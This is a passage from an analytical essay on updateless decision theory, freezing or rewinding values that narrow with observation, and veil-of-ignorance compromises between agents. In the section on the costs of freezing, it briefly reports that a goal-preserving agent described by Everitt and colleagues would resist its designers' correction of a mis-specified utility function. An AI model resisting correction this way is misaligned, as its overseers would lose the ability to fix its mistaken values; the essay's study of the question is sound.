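| Tails | Heads | 1/4 | 1 | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Tails | Tails | 1/4 | 1 | −$100 | −$100 |

Only the last two rows count, because the agent had already stopped caring about the others when it froze its preferences. A policy of paying on the first coin is worth 1/4 × (−100) + 1/4 × (−100) = −$50, so the agent refuses. A policy of paying on the second is worth 1/4 × 10,000 + 1/4 × (−100) = $2,475, so it pays. It saw both coins land tails, but it saw the second after noon, when an observation could no longer reduce the weight of the heads world.

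If the agent had frozen its values at 10 o'clock, every row would have a weight of 1, and paying on either coin would be worth $4,950. It would then act like an agent that later rewound its values to 10 o'clock. If it had waited until 2 o'clock to freeze them, it would refuse to pay both times. Whether it pays depends on when it sees the coin, not when the coin lands. If the first coin had stayed under a cup until 12:30, the agent that froze its values at noon would pay on that one as well.

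A causal decision theorist can also rewrite itself at noon, but then the time of Omega's prediction matters too. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the successor such an agent would write if it expected to meet predictors. In Newcomb's problem, the successor leaves the $1,000 if Omega made its prediction by examining the successor, but takes it if Omega examined the original agent and worked out from it what the successor would do. The entry describes the moment of rewriting as having "magical significance" for the successor, and any agents the successor creates will treat the same moment as special.

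The two kinds of agent therefore part ways when Omega makes its prediction before noon about a coin that lands after noon.

| Agent sees the coin | Omega makes its prediction | UDT agent that froze its care weights at noon | Causal agent that rewrote itself at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 12:30 | Refuses | Refuses |
| 1:00 | 11:30 | Pays | Refuses |
| 1:00 | 12:30 | Pays | Pays |

For some predictions, causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes from any viewpoint after the agent's birth, however early. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor that works from the agent's DNA at birth.

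Soares and Fallenstein describe a similar trap, which they call retro-blackmail. A researcher obtains an agent's original source code and will release a computer virus only if he becomes confident that the agent would pay him off. The agent can rewrite itself after he gets the code but before he decides. If it were going to make itself refuse all such demands, he could foresee this from the code and wouldn't release the virus. The causal agent doesn't make the change because it thinks nothing it does now can affect what he concludes from its old code, so it ends up paying.

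In the comments on *Can you control the past*, one reader imagined two believers in causal decision theory who hear of Newcomb's problem and immediately decide to commit themselves. Another replied that their commitment would govern only predictions that Omega bases on them after the conversation, even if Omega had foreseen the conversation. He concluded that a causal agent has no real way to fix itself. Freezing care weights therefore does what its supporters want only for an agent that already chooses among policies as UDT does.

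### Writing "me" into the function

A selfish agent that freezes its values needs a utility function over worlds that favours one person. The function can contain either a description of that person, such as a record of their memories and brain structure, or a pointer to whoever has the goal. The file offset that Dai's reader compared to a human goal is such a pointer.

Dai's egoist, whose copy may take 1 unit of pleasure or give the other copy 2, shows how these methods differ.

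| How the function picks out "me" | Value of taking | Value of giving | What the chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description that fits both copies, adding up their welfare | 1 | 2 | Gives |
| A description that fits only the other copy | 0 | 2 | Gives |
| A description that fits only the chooser | 1 | 0 | Takes |
| A pointer that each copy follows for himself | 1 | 0 | Takes |
| A pointer that the original follows beforehand, to himself and everyone who continues his life | 1 | 2 | Gives |

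Whichever description is used, the original and both copies agree about what the chooser should do, because they all rank outcomes with the same function. But some of the three may no longer be selfish. If the description includes a detail that only one copy has, such as waking up in the left-hand room, the copy in the right-hand room will spend his life working for somebody else. A description that is too loose may also fit strangers, and one that is too exact will soon fit nobody, because people change. The agent would do better with something like "whoever continues the life of the person who fits this description at noon".

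If each copy follows the pointer for himself, a selfish person gets what he wants, but the original difficulty returns because the same words lead each copy to himself. Such a pointer is still an indexical preference, since nobody can follow it without knowing where the pointer is. To freeze his values with a pointer, the agent has to follow it once, when he freezes them, and write down the person it leads to.

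One reader of *Where do selfish values come from?* asked what happens if the agent isn't in the same place as the person it cares about. Someone might carry the agent in a backpack, or it might work over the internet. The reader also imagined a selfish agent that writes a more powerful AI to look after it. If the agent copied its own pointer into the AI, the AI would look after itself. So even an agent that manages with a pointer would need a description to specify whom the AI should care about.

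Dai had objected that humans are not born with such a description. The reader who proposed the pointer replied that a brain doesn't need one if it contains something with a known relation to the person. Past states of one's own brain would work, and one can learn about them, in principle in any detail, from memory or from accounts of one's own behaviour. An instinctive sense of oneself is enough to point to a description, even though it isn't one itself.

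This explains well how people can favour themselves without a description of themselves. It doesn't show that their values are fixed, because each copy would still follow an instinctive pointer to himself. Another reader, citing developmental psychology, suggested that an infant first has to form the concept of a person, which applies to itself and others, and then learns concern for itself and for others at different rates. If so, a human being can't freeze selfish values until he has made a great many observations.

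### What freezing costs

The choice of noon was arbitrary. Suppose two agents have the same history and evidence, but one froze its preferences at 10 o'clock and the other at 12. They will answer Omega differently about the 11 o'clock coin, and neither can justify the difference by anything about the coin, the money or the people involved. Because the answer depends on when an agent freezes, agents also have a reason to hurry. At 10 o'clock the agent could still have secured $4,950 in expectation from the first coin, but by noon it no longer wanted to. If the case for freezing is sound, an agent should freeze as soon as it understands the case, before it has thought much about what it is fixing.

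Freezing values in haste is dangerous because it preserves mistaken values as firmly as good ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their goal-preserving agent will resist its designers if they specify its utility function wrongly and then try to correct it. A man who freezes his values at twenty and decides at forty that he had cared too little about friendship will be unable to change how much he values it. He can still learn facts, and he could guard against error by fixing a rule such as "value whatever careful reflection would lead me to value". But he would then have to decide in advance which later changes count as reflection and which merely narrow his concern, as the bell does to Paul's. This is often hard to decide. For example, parents start to care far more about one baby than about others when they learn that it is theirs, and few would call this a mistake.

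Another of Christiano's readers objected that if our later selves are separate agents, fixing our values in place looks a lot like brainwashing other people into agreeing with us. Christiano accepted that a creature with changing goals should respect its successors' values much as it respects anyone else's. He thought the case for keeping one's present values was unusually clear with the transparent boxes, because in that problem they are a reasonable compromise among the values of the possible later selves.

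That answer works for Paul at 7:30, but it doesn't help someone who freezes his preferences only after his concern has narrowed. Suppose each copy of Paul hears or fails to hear the bell at 8 o'clock, then at noon permanently fixes a weight of 1 on himself and 0 on the other. If someone duplicates one of them again at 1 o'clock, the two new copies will give each other full weight, and either would give up 1 unit for the other to get 2. Neither would do the same for the man in the other city, though he may be almost as much like them as they are like each other. They might still cooperate with him when both sides stand to gain. But when only one side can help, it won't, and nothing any of them later learns will make the two sides care about each other again.

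## Rewinding values to an earlier state

The copies of Paul who froze their preferences at noon had already stopped caring about each other, so freezing only made that permanent. To get back the concern they had at 7:30, they would have to rewind their values to that time. Dai suggested in *Where do selfish values come from?* that a person might do this because he can decide it was a mistake to let observations change his values, but that a narrowing AI would not.

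The bell shows why someone might think so. At 8 o'clock the copy in the bell city learned only which city he was in, not how much a stubbed toe hurts the man in the other city or what that man is like. At 7:30 he would hardly have said that learning his own location was a reason to stop caring about somebody else. If he looks back and still agrees, he may treat the change as an accident, like a man who realises he disliked a colleague only because he had a headache. Dai argued only that people can make this judgement, not that it is correct.

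People may have other motives for returning to earlier values. *What we owe the past*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists some reasons to give weight to the views of earlier people, including our past selves: they may have been right, our decisions can affect their utility, and our successors may respect our preferences in return. The writer accepts the first reason but doubts that people now give it too little weight.

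### Four people and two digits

If Dai's narrowing agent undoes its changes in reverse order, it starts caring again about the people it had stopped caring about, beginning with the most recently removed. Suppose there are four people, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent is 00 but doesn't know this at first. It learns its first digit and then its second, and each time it stops caring about anyone whose digit is different. It can then give 1 unit of welfare to 00, 2 units to 01 or 3 units to 10. The value of a gift is its size multiplied by the recipient's care weight.

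| Care weights the agent uses | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 | Value of 1 to 00 | Value of 2 to 01 | Value of 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present weights, no rewind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| One step back | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **2** | 0 |
| Two steps back | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | **3** |

The agent keeps the unit for itself if it doesn't rewind, gives 2 units to 01 after one step back, and gives 3 units to 10 after two. It knows throughout that it is 00. Rewinding changes its weights but not its knowledge, so in the last row it gives to 10 knowing that it will get nothing.

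The complete rewind ends in impartial concern because Dai stipulated that the agent begins by caring about everyone, which in this model means equally. If the agent had begun with a weight of 2 on people whose labels start with 0 and a weight of 1 on the others, the three gifts would be worth 2, 4 and 3 after a complete rewind, and the agent would give to 01. This bias wouldn't be selfish, because person 10 would have started with the same bias and would make the same choice. A complete rewind therefore removes selfishness whenever all agents start with the same weights, but it leads to impartial concern only if those weights also value everyone equally.

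The result of a partial rewind depends on the order in which the agent learned things. If 00 had learned its second digit first, it would have dropped 01 and 11, then 10. One step back would then restore 10, and the agent would give away 3 units instead of 2. If it had learned both digits at once, one step back would return it to its starting values. These agents all end up with the same knowledge and the same selfish values, but only a complete rewind gives them all the same result.

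### Freezing early and rewinding late

Suppose the agent had frozen its preferences after learning its first digit. Its utility function would have been

U = welfare of 00 + welfare of 01,

and learning the second digit would have made no difference to it. If the agent instead lets its values narrow and later goes back one step, it ends up with exactly the same function. From then on, the early freezer and the late rewinder make the same choices.

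An agent that freezes its values does so while it still cares about 01, whereas an agent that rewinds them decides to after it has stopped caring.

| Decision | Weights at the time | Value of going ahead | Value of doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze after the first digit | 1 on 00, 1 on 01 | 2, because it will later give 2 to 01 | 1, because it will later keep 1 |
| Rewind one step after the second digit | 1 on 00, 0 on 01 | 0, because it will give 2 to 01 | 1, because it will keep 1 |

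After one digit, the agent values this utility function 1 unit more than the alternative, but after two digits it values the same function 1 unit less. This is why a narrowing AI that judges by its current values will freeze them and never rewind.

Waiting to rewind can also mean missing a chance to give. If the chance comes after the second digit but before the rewind, the agent keeps the unit, and 01 loses the 2 units for good. A rewinder also needs a record of its earlier weights, or a way to work them out, whereas a freezer only has to copy its current ones. But someone who rewinds at forty has seen how his values changed and can decide which changes he regrets, while someone who froze his at twenty had to guess at both.

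For a rewind to last, the agent must also freeze its values afterward. Suppose 00 rewinds all the way and then learns a third digit. If observations can still change its weights, it will immediately stop caring about everybody whose third digit is different and will need to rewind again. Someone who thinks the first narrowing was a mistake has the same reason to prevent the next one.

### Going back to earlier preferences as well as earlier beliefs

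Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, came to rewinding by a different route, by examining how UDT uses the past. In the version he discusses, an agent in a state of knowledge Y imagines going back to an earlier state of knowledge X. It looks for the policy that would maximise its utility function given what it expected at X, then does what that policy prescribes for Y. The earlier self has less information and little time to think, but it uses the present agent's utility function. Ngo found this suspicious because it is unclear how an agent that goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is could still know what it cares about.

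Ngo first considered leaving U out of what the earlier self receives. The earlier self could then choose a policy P(Y, U), which takes both the later knowledge and the later utility function as inputs, and aim to do well according to every utility function it might later have. This would require adding up the utilities of agents who want different things, and he knew of no standard way to do that. He therefore considered having the earlier self also choose a rule V that turns a state of knowledge into a utility function. P(Y) would then maximise V(Y) across the situations the earlier self expected.

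Ngo withdrew this second version without explaining what was wrong with it. The example of the chess player with a bug in its interface suggests one fault, which is that an agent free to choose both P and V could choose a V that gives every outcome the highest score. Every policy would then be optimal.

Ngo's final suggestion was that the agent must also go back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, and choose both P and V to maximise that. U′ includes preferences about how the agent's values should develop. In the model with four people, the agent gives all four a weight of 1 before it sees its first digit. It would choose a V that keeps those weights whatever digits it sees, and a P that gives 3 units to person 10. Ngo admitted that it seems strange to let an earlier self tell you to change your utility function. But he doubted this was any stranger than letting it tell you how to act,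 since you got your present values from somewhere. He thought the change would bring UDT closer to an ethical theory.

One reader replied that older work on UDT had assumed a fixed preference, separate from what the agent knows. On that assumption, going back to an earlier state of knowledge already preserved the preference the agent had then. A different "current" utility function that appeared later was a bug, and an agent following UDT would ignore it. Ngo answered that he found it misleading to suppose that agents have their prior and utility function from the start. The reader agreed that this assumption was a simplification, but said it was the right one for reading the older texts.

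Both seem right. If an agent's preferences never change, U and U′ are the same, and Ngo's extra step has no effect. The step matters for an agent whose values narrow, which Dai's 2011 post had already described. If such an agent returns to its earlier beliefs but keeps its present weights, it still gives nothing to 01 or 10, because it places zero value on gifts to them no matter how much knowledge it sets aside.

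### Whether the present agent has a reason to go back

Christiano would have Paul keep his concern for both copies if he could, but didn't think Paul would particularly want to rewind values that had already changed. In his view, ordinary moral and decision-theoretic arguments are strong enough here to restore a high degree of altruism towards one's copies, and to lead to outcomes that could hardly be improved for one copy without harming another.

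We can test this by letting all four people give. Each can keep 1 unit, give 2 units to the person who shares only their first digit, or 3 units to the person who shares only their second.

| What the others do | 00 keeps its unit | 00 rewinds completely and gives 3 away |
|---|---|---|
| All keep their units | 00 ends up with 1 | 00 ends up with 0 |
| All rewind completely | 00 ends up with 4 | 00 ends up with 3 |

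Everyone does better if all four rewind than if none do, but whatever the others do, 00 does better by keeping its unit. If 00 thinks the others will decide as it does, it expects to get 3 by giving and 1 by keeping, so it gives. It can do this for purely selfish reasons, without changing its values. This supports Christiano's view that copies can treat each other well without rewinding.

As with the copies of Paul, this doesn't work when only 00 has anything to give. Moral arguments might still persuade it to give, but an agent that acts on them already partly agrees with Dai, because it thinks it has a reason to help 10 that doesn't come from its narrowed preferences.

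That also suggests why a person might want to rewind. The table for the late rewinder counts only the welfare of the people the agent still cares about. But a person may also want to have the right values, and this wish can survive while her concern for other people shrinks. Dai later said that if his future self follows something like UDT, it will be because that self thinks doing so is right, by its best understanding of philosophy, not because of an earlier commitment. Someone could rewind for the same kind of reason, but she would have to be convinced now that the narrowing of her concern was a mistake. An agent whose values have narrowed in every respect could not be convinced of this.

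A selfish person can deny that it was a mistake. One LessWrong contributor discussed someone who failed to commit herself in advance and later had selfish reasons to act differently, and could see no reply to her unless selfish values of this kind are somehow wrong. The four-person model doesn't show that they are. It shows that 00's earlier self would be disappointed in 00, but 00 can accept that and keep its unit.

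Christiano also leans towards being generous about how human values have drifted over the past few thousand years, partly because we could have been in the place of people who lived then. He is more cautious about changes of a sufficiently new kind. This policy treats past and future changes differently, and it fits his advice to Paul.

### Tastes and moral learning

A person who went back to all the values he had at twenty would lose his selfishness, but he might also lose his love of opera, his belief that animals matter, and whatever he has learned about friendship. Taken literally, the idea that observations should never change our values implies that he should not have acquired any of these. A more plausible claim is that learning which person one is should not change how much anyone counts.

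Acquired tastes can survive a rewind of this narrower kind. Suppose 00 has come to love opera, and its gift to itself is a ticket that it now enjoys as much as 4 units instead of 1. After a complete rewind of its care weights, it compares 4 for itself with 2 for 01 and 3 for 10, and it keeps the ticket because it would benefit the most. Any of the others would also give 00 the ticket. If 00 rewound its taste as well, it would value the ticket at 1 and give 3 units to 10. But an impartial agent has no reason to ignore the taste, since it is a fact about what is good for 00.

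We can tell moral learning from self-preference by asking how the other three people would have changed on learning the corresponding thing. When 00 learns its first digit, it stops caring about 10 and 11. When 10 learns its own first digit, it stops caring about 00 and 01, which is the opposite change. But if 00 became convinced that fish feel pain and began to care about them, the same evidence should have the same effect on 10. This change doesn't depend on who is learning, so undoing self-preference gives us no reason to undo it.

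The test is harder to accept when applied to parental love. Parents who learn which baby is theirs come to favour different babies, just as the copies come to favour different Pauls. By this test, their devotion is a wider form of self-preference, and a complete rewind would remove it. Some people will accept that result, and others will take it as evidence that some changes of this kind are not mistakes. Ngo's U′ offers a way to avoid the result, because a person's earlier preferences can include preferences about how her values should develop. Someone who always hoped to have a special love for her own children could return to her earlier values and still keep that love.

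Another reader of Dai's post interpreted the narrowing agent as having one goal all along, called "selfishness". The agent begins with incomplete information about what that goal is and learns more from its observations. On this reading, there is nothing to undo, and rewinding would throw away what the agent had learned. The agent doesn't want to freeze either, because it would be fixing a mere estimate of its goal.

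This reading fits a machine that must serve its owner but doesn't yet know which of the four people that is. If each is equally likely and it must choose a gift now, its best choice is to give 3 units to 10, which is worth 3/4 of a unit to the owner on average. If it finds out first, it can give the owner 1, 2, 3 or nothing, depending on who it is, and the average rises to 1.5. 00's position is different because all four people exist and each has the same goal. Before it learns its label, giving to 10 is worth 3/4 to it, since it has one chance in four of being 10. Once it knows its label it keeps the unit, which is a worse choice by its original standard because that policy was worth only 1/4.

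One reader wondered whether people's values are really selfish, or whether people unconsciously assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. He compared the second possibility to a machine that wants staples but is stuck with the belief that making paperclips makes staples. If people are like that machine, they need to correct a mistaken belief, and going back to an earlier set of values may not help. He suspected that neuroscience alone couldn't settle which description is right, because the choice is partly a moral judgement.

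### The missing first state

The narrowing agent starts in a definite state, with a weight of 1 on everyone. Humans probably never had a starting state like this, since a newborn doesn't care about all of humanity. According to the reader who drew on developmental psychology, a newborn has yet to learn concern for anyone, including itself, and how fast it learns concern for itself and for others depends on how strongly it picks up other people's emotions.

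If that is right, rewinding a person removes their concern for others as well as for themselves. Suppose an adult has learned to give himself a weight of 1 and everyone else a weight of 0.3. The three gifts are worth 1, 0.6 and 0.9 to him, so he keeps the unit. Rewinding him to the beginning sets all the weights to 0. He is no longer selfish, but every gift is now worth nothing to him, so he has no reason to give anything to anyone.

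Rewinding further, to before birth, doesn't help. Another reader described a population of agents that begin with random ways of deciding whose survival to promote. After a few generations, most of the survivors promote their own survival. There are also a few small groups whose members promote each other's survival, but these tend to fall apart. This might explain how selfish preferences can develop from ones that had no reference to "me". But the starting preferences are a random mixture, and nobody would rewind to them in the belief that they were right.

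A person could instead rewind to a hypothetical state, adopting the values he would have had if he had known nothing about himself. Those values depend on what he imagines not knowing. Ann may end up caring about every human if she imagines not knowing which human she is, or about every animal if she imagines not knowing which animal she is. One contributor to LessWrong warned that an agent that forgets too much may have no clear preference left. He also pointed out that forgetting something means becoming a different, more ignorant agent, so an agent deciding how much to forget is choosing whose decisions to follow.

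## Choosing values from behind a veil of ignorance

Philosophers use the term "veil of ignorance" for a hypothetical position in which a person chooses without knowing who he is or what he values. Someone who adopts the values he would have had in that position isn't really returning to earlier values, since he may never have had them.

The veil avoids the problem that newborns pose for rewinding. Someone whose earliest self cared about nobody has no lost concern to recover, but he can still ask what he would choose if he might turn out to be anyone. The chooser he imagines can even be completely selfish. In the four-person model, a selfish chooser who doesn't know its label gives 3 units to person 10 because it might be person 10, whereas the rewound agent made the same gift because it had once cared about person 10. The veil can also remove a bias that a rewind would restore. An agent that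 started out favouring people whose labels begin with 0 gave to person 01 after a complete rewind, but it would give to person 10 from behind the veil.

### Equal chances or the worst-off

The economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls drew different conclusions from the veil. Harsanyi's chooser thinks she is equally likely to be any of n people, so her expected utility is

(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

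which is simply average utility. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, defended this average as the measure of how well a society is doing. Rawls's chooser puts no probabilities on who she will be. She follows maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and so protects whoever ends up at the bottom.

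| Arrangement | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Unequal | 2 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Harsanyi's chooser takes the unequal arrangement and Rawls's takes the equal one, because only Harsanyi's assumes equal probabilities. Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025), in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*, doubt that the disagreement is as deep as it looks, because Rawls treated maximin as a rule of thumb for special conditions. One condition is that the chooser cares very little about anything above the minimum she can guarantee herself. Suppose each unit above 4 is worth only a tenth of a unit to her. The unequal arrangement then gives 2, 4.4 and 4.4. The average is 3.6, less than the guaranteed 4, so Harsanyi's chooser would also prefer the equal arrangement.

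Whether the chooser averages or follows maximin matters in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose the chooser might turn out to be either the person who sees heads or the person who sees tails. A chooser who averages would pay. In Dai's version of the case, a chooser who follows maximin would refuse, because paying leaves one of the two with nothing and refusing leaves both with $100. Rawls meant his principles for a society's institutions, not for cases like this, but the example shows that the veil alone doesn't determine whether to pay. Maximin also provides no basis for choosing what 00 should do in the four-person model, because person 11 gets nothing whatever 00 does.

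Dai's list of open problems in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* includes the idea that different ways of reasoning about which observer one is are really different preferences. He was unsure whether this is right and, if it is, where such preferences come from. If it is right, Harsanyi's assumption that "I have an equal chance of being each of these people" is another way of saying "I care about each of them equally". Whoever set the equal chances would then have assumed impartiality from the start, rather than deriving it from selfishness behind the veil.

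### Not knowing what one values

At 7:30 Paul doesn't know which city he is in, but he knows that he and the other copy both dislike pain. He can weigh their pains against each other because he can measure both on the same scale. Harsanyi (2008) observes in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that comparing people's utilities would pose no problem if everyone had the same utility function. The comparison becomes difficult when the chooser might be a person with different tastes, and has to forget her own tastes as well as who she is.

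Ngo argued that people who discuss UDT nearly always have the agent forget facts and hardly ever have it forget values. The one exception he recalled was a brief remark by Christiano that an agent might return to a position where it is "mostly ignorant about the content of my values". Christiano doesn't develop this idea in his essay on the bell, where Paul loses track of which Paul he is but keeps his tastes. In *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, he likewise says that following updateless theories in practice means doing things that are bad for yourself in your own situation but good for yourself in other situations. That is easier to accept when the person in the other situation wants what you want.

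### Lollipops and paperclips

Ngo's own example has two possible worlds. In world L, lollipops are easy to make and paperclips are hard, and in world P the reverse is true. You want only paperclips, and you find yourself in L. Someone who wants only lollipops asks for your resources. He says that before he knew which world this was, he committed to giving everything he had to people like you if it was P, provided they would do the same for him in L. Ngo thinks an agent that follows UDT would hand over its resources.

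Suppose each agent has 10 resources and the two worlds, L and P, are equally likely. In L, one resource makes 1 lollipop or 0.1 paperclips, and in P it makes 0.1 lollipops or 1 paperclip.

| Policy | Lollipops in L | Lollipops in P | Average | Paperclips in L | Paperclips in P | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent makes what it wants | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 10 | 5.5 |
| Both make whatever is easy | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

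Trading raises each agent's expected score from 5.5 to 10. Each agent counts only its own good, so nobody needs to know how many lollipops a paperclip is worth. The odds don't have to be even. If L has probability q, the lollipop lover expects 1 + 9q without the trade and 20q with it, so it gains whenever q is above 1/11. The paperclip lover likewise gains whenever q is below 10/11. One of Ngo's readers pointed out that there is no privileged way to choose such a prior, but both agents gain from the trade for any q between 1/11 and 10/11.

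Both agents in the trade know their values but not which world they live in. Now suppose a single agent has 20 resources and knows it is in L, but doesn't know its values. It thinks it equally likely that it wants only lollipops or only paperclips. It can make 20 lollipops or 2 paperclips. If one paperclip counts for as much as k lollipops, making lollipops is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 and making paperclips is worth 0.5 × 2 × k = k. So the agent should make lollipops if k is below 10 and paperclips if k is above 10. Splitting its resources doesn't help, because every mixture has a value between the two.

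We can't determine k from the example. An agent that wants only paperclips will make as many as it can whether each one is worth 1 to it or 1,000. We can't infer the number from its gambles either, since it would take an even chance of 3 paperclips over a certain 1 on either scale. Production rates don't settle the question, because making a paperclip means giving up 10 lollipops in L but a tenth of a lollipop in P. The trade doesn't settle it either, because one agent gained 4.5 lollipops and the other gained 4.5 paperclips.

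A reader suggested to Ngo that the agent could avoid the problem by wanting a single quantity, U, and treating lollipops or paperclips as means of getting it. Learning what it values would then be like learning any other fact. But the agent can't see U, so it needs a rule for working out how much U it has got from what it made. Any such rule has to specify how much U a lollipop yields to one kind of agent and how much a paperclip yields to the other, and the ratio of those two amounts is k. The reader himself didn't think that real agents deliberate this way. Ngo's proposal to choose by an earlier set of preferences also needs those preferences to contain a ratio. Someone trying to weigh the preferences of his past and future selves lacks such a ratio too.

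### Looking for an exchange rate

Harsanyi proved a theorem that goes part of the way. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies it to agents who reason alike, want different things and cannot communicate. He assumes that if every agent likes one gamble at least as much as another, their compromise should rank it at least as high. If the agents and the compromise all follow expected utility theory, the compromise must then be equivalent to

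λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

where each weight λ is zero or more. Harsanyi's original proof contained an error, but others have since proved the result correctly.

In the example, the compromise is a weighted sum of the numbers of lollipops and paperclips, and k is the paperclip weight divided by the lollipop weight. The theorem doesn't determine k, and even allows a weight of zero on everyone except oneself. Harsanyi proposed putting everyone's utilities into equal units and then weighting them equally, but as Oesterheld says, this only moves the problem from choosing weights to choosing units. If we multiply the paperclip lover's utility function by 100, it still describes the same preferences, but equal weighting now counts paperclips a hundred times as much.

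Harsanyi thought that facts about people could determine the units for comparing their utilities. If he had a spare ticket to a Mozart concert, he would try to work out which of his friends would enjoy it most, and he didn't think this question was meaningless. He proposed an extended utility function V(A, R), in which A is a person's position, including his resources, and R lists the psychological traits that make his tastes different from other people's. V represents the laws of psychology and is the same for everybody. If we knew V, we could calculate how much utility one person would get from a paperclip and another from a lollipop. Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V and will make mistakes, especially about people from distant cultures, but these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. He was less confident about a few cases, such as whether admirers of some very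 esoteric abstract art enjoy it as much as they claim.

In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng also defends such comparisons. He draws on the nineteenth-century idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If a lollipop makes a lollipop lover happier by one increment and a paperclip makes a paperclip lover happier by five, k is 5. This approach is sensible for humans, but it gives no answer for a machine that makes paperclips and feels nothing, which is closer to the agent in the example.

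Rawls's rule, maximin, also requires us to compare people, but in a different way from averaging. To average, we have to compare gains and losses, such as whether the concert adds more to this friend's life or to that one's. Maximin requires us to compare levels, because we have to know who is worst off. Adding 100 to every number on one person's scale never changes which arrangement has the higher average, but it can change who seems to be worst off.

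An agent could also put everyone on a common scale by convention, counting each one's best possible outcome as 1 and the worst as 0. In world L, 20 resources make at most 20 lollipops or 2 paperclips, so a lollipop counts for 1/20 and a paperclip for 1/2. This makes k equal to 10, and the agent is indifferent. If the scale also includes the possible outcomes in P, each good could reach 20, k falls to 1, and the agent makes lollipops. The agent's choice therefore depends on which possible outcomes the scale includes.

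Oesterheld also objects that some agents would lose by accepting this convention. If a millionaire and a beggar compromise on equal terms, the millionaire spends half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and gets almost nothing back. Or suppose one agent cares mostly about an outcome that is hardly ever attainable, while another is fully satisfied in about half of all situations. The second agent nearly always has more to gain on the common scale, so the first rarely gets his way.

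He therefore prefers weights that give every agent the same expected gain from the compromise. This still requires comparing lollipops with paperclips. If L has a probability of 0.9, the trade raises the lollipop lover's expectation from 9.1 to 18 lollipops and the paperclip lover's from 1.9 to 2 paperclips. Whether a gain of 8.9 lollipops equals a gain of 0.1 paperclips again depends on k. But a wrong k does less harm here, because it only affects how the agents share the gains and cannot make anyone worse off than before.

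### Weights chosen before the facts are known

An agent that sets weights by expected gains may want to change them when it learns more. Oesterheld illustrates this with a machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. Tomorrow both will learn the flavour, and each will press one of two buttons. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20 per cent more to the other agent. The two cannot communicate, but they think so much alike that they will settle on the same compromise.

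Suppose the selfish button sends 1 unit of cake, and both flavours are equally likely. A unit is worth 2 to an agent who prefers its flavour and 1 to the other agent. The next day, the machine turns out to make vanilla.

| Compromise | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Each agent's average before the flavour is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Weights set after learning the flavour: 2 on agent 1, 1 on agent 2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
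| Equal weights set the day before | 0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |

With equal weights, agent 1 gives its cake away, since 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 is more than 1, and agent 2 keeps its own. Both agents expected the most from equal weights the day before, although once the flavour is known, these weights look unfair to agent 1 and doubling its weight seems more natural. Oesterheld concludes that the agents should commit to the equal, updateless weights, even though each has a good chance of losing by doing so. He doubts that the weights would shift much in the larger compromise that interests him, among agents across an enormous universe, because nobody is likely to find out enough about distant places to know who is losing.

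Updateless weights settle when an agent should choose its exchange rate, but not what the rate should be. The cake case seems to supply a rate only because the two agents are mirror images of each other on the first day, which makes equal weights the obvious choice. L and P are mirror images too, so an agent that knows neither its world nor its values has some reason to set k to 1. The agent that has only ever considered L can't rely on that symmetry.

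### Choosing a principle for its news value

Gustafsson and Mogensen raise a different problem, that a choice behind the veil can reveal who is choosing. They discuss ideal contractualism, the view that just principles are the ones rational, self-interested people would choose for their institutions behind a veil. Suppose the first generation can either consume everything and have no descendants, or save and have descendants who live much better. If the choosers believe their choice will causally determine whether the second generation exists, they can infer that they are in the first, since they already exist, and so they vote to save nothing.

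The proposed remedy is for the choosers to treat their agreement only as evidence of which principles govern their society, not as a cause of anything. They follow evidential decision theory, so they pick the principle they would be most pleased to learn they had picked. They would rather learn that they had chosen to save, because then they may well be in the second generation, whereas if they chose to save nothing, they would learn that they are almost certainly in the first.

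The value of the news depends on how likely one is to be in a generation that might never exist. Without saving, the first generation gets 5. With saving, it gets 1, and there is a 50% chance of a second generation of the same size, which would get 13.

| How the chooser assigns her chances | Calculation | Value of saving |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each generation, supposing it exists | (1 + 13) / 2 | 7 |
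| Equal chance of each of the three possible positions | (1 + 13 + 1) / 3 | 5 |
| An even chance that the second generation exists, then equal chances among those who do | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 1 | 4 |

Depending on the method, saving is better than, equal to or worse than not saving. To decide among the methods, Gustafsson and Mogensen look at choices made in sequence. On the first path, the first generation has even chances of getting 2 or 10. On the second, it has an even chance of getting 11. Otherwise it must choose between getting 3 with no descendants and getting 7 with descendants who get 1. A chooser who uses the top row's method would have the descendants, because the average of 7 and 1 is 4, which is more than 3. Foreseeing this, she averages the 9 that the first generation expects on the second path with the descendants' 1, and values that path at 5. She values the first path at 6,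 so she takes it, and her generation gets 2 or 10. If she had taken the second path and declined to have descendants, the same people would have had 3 or 11.

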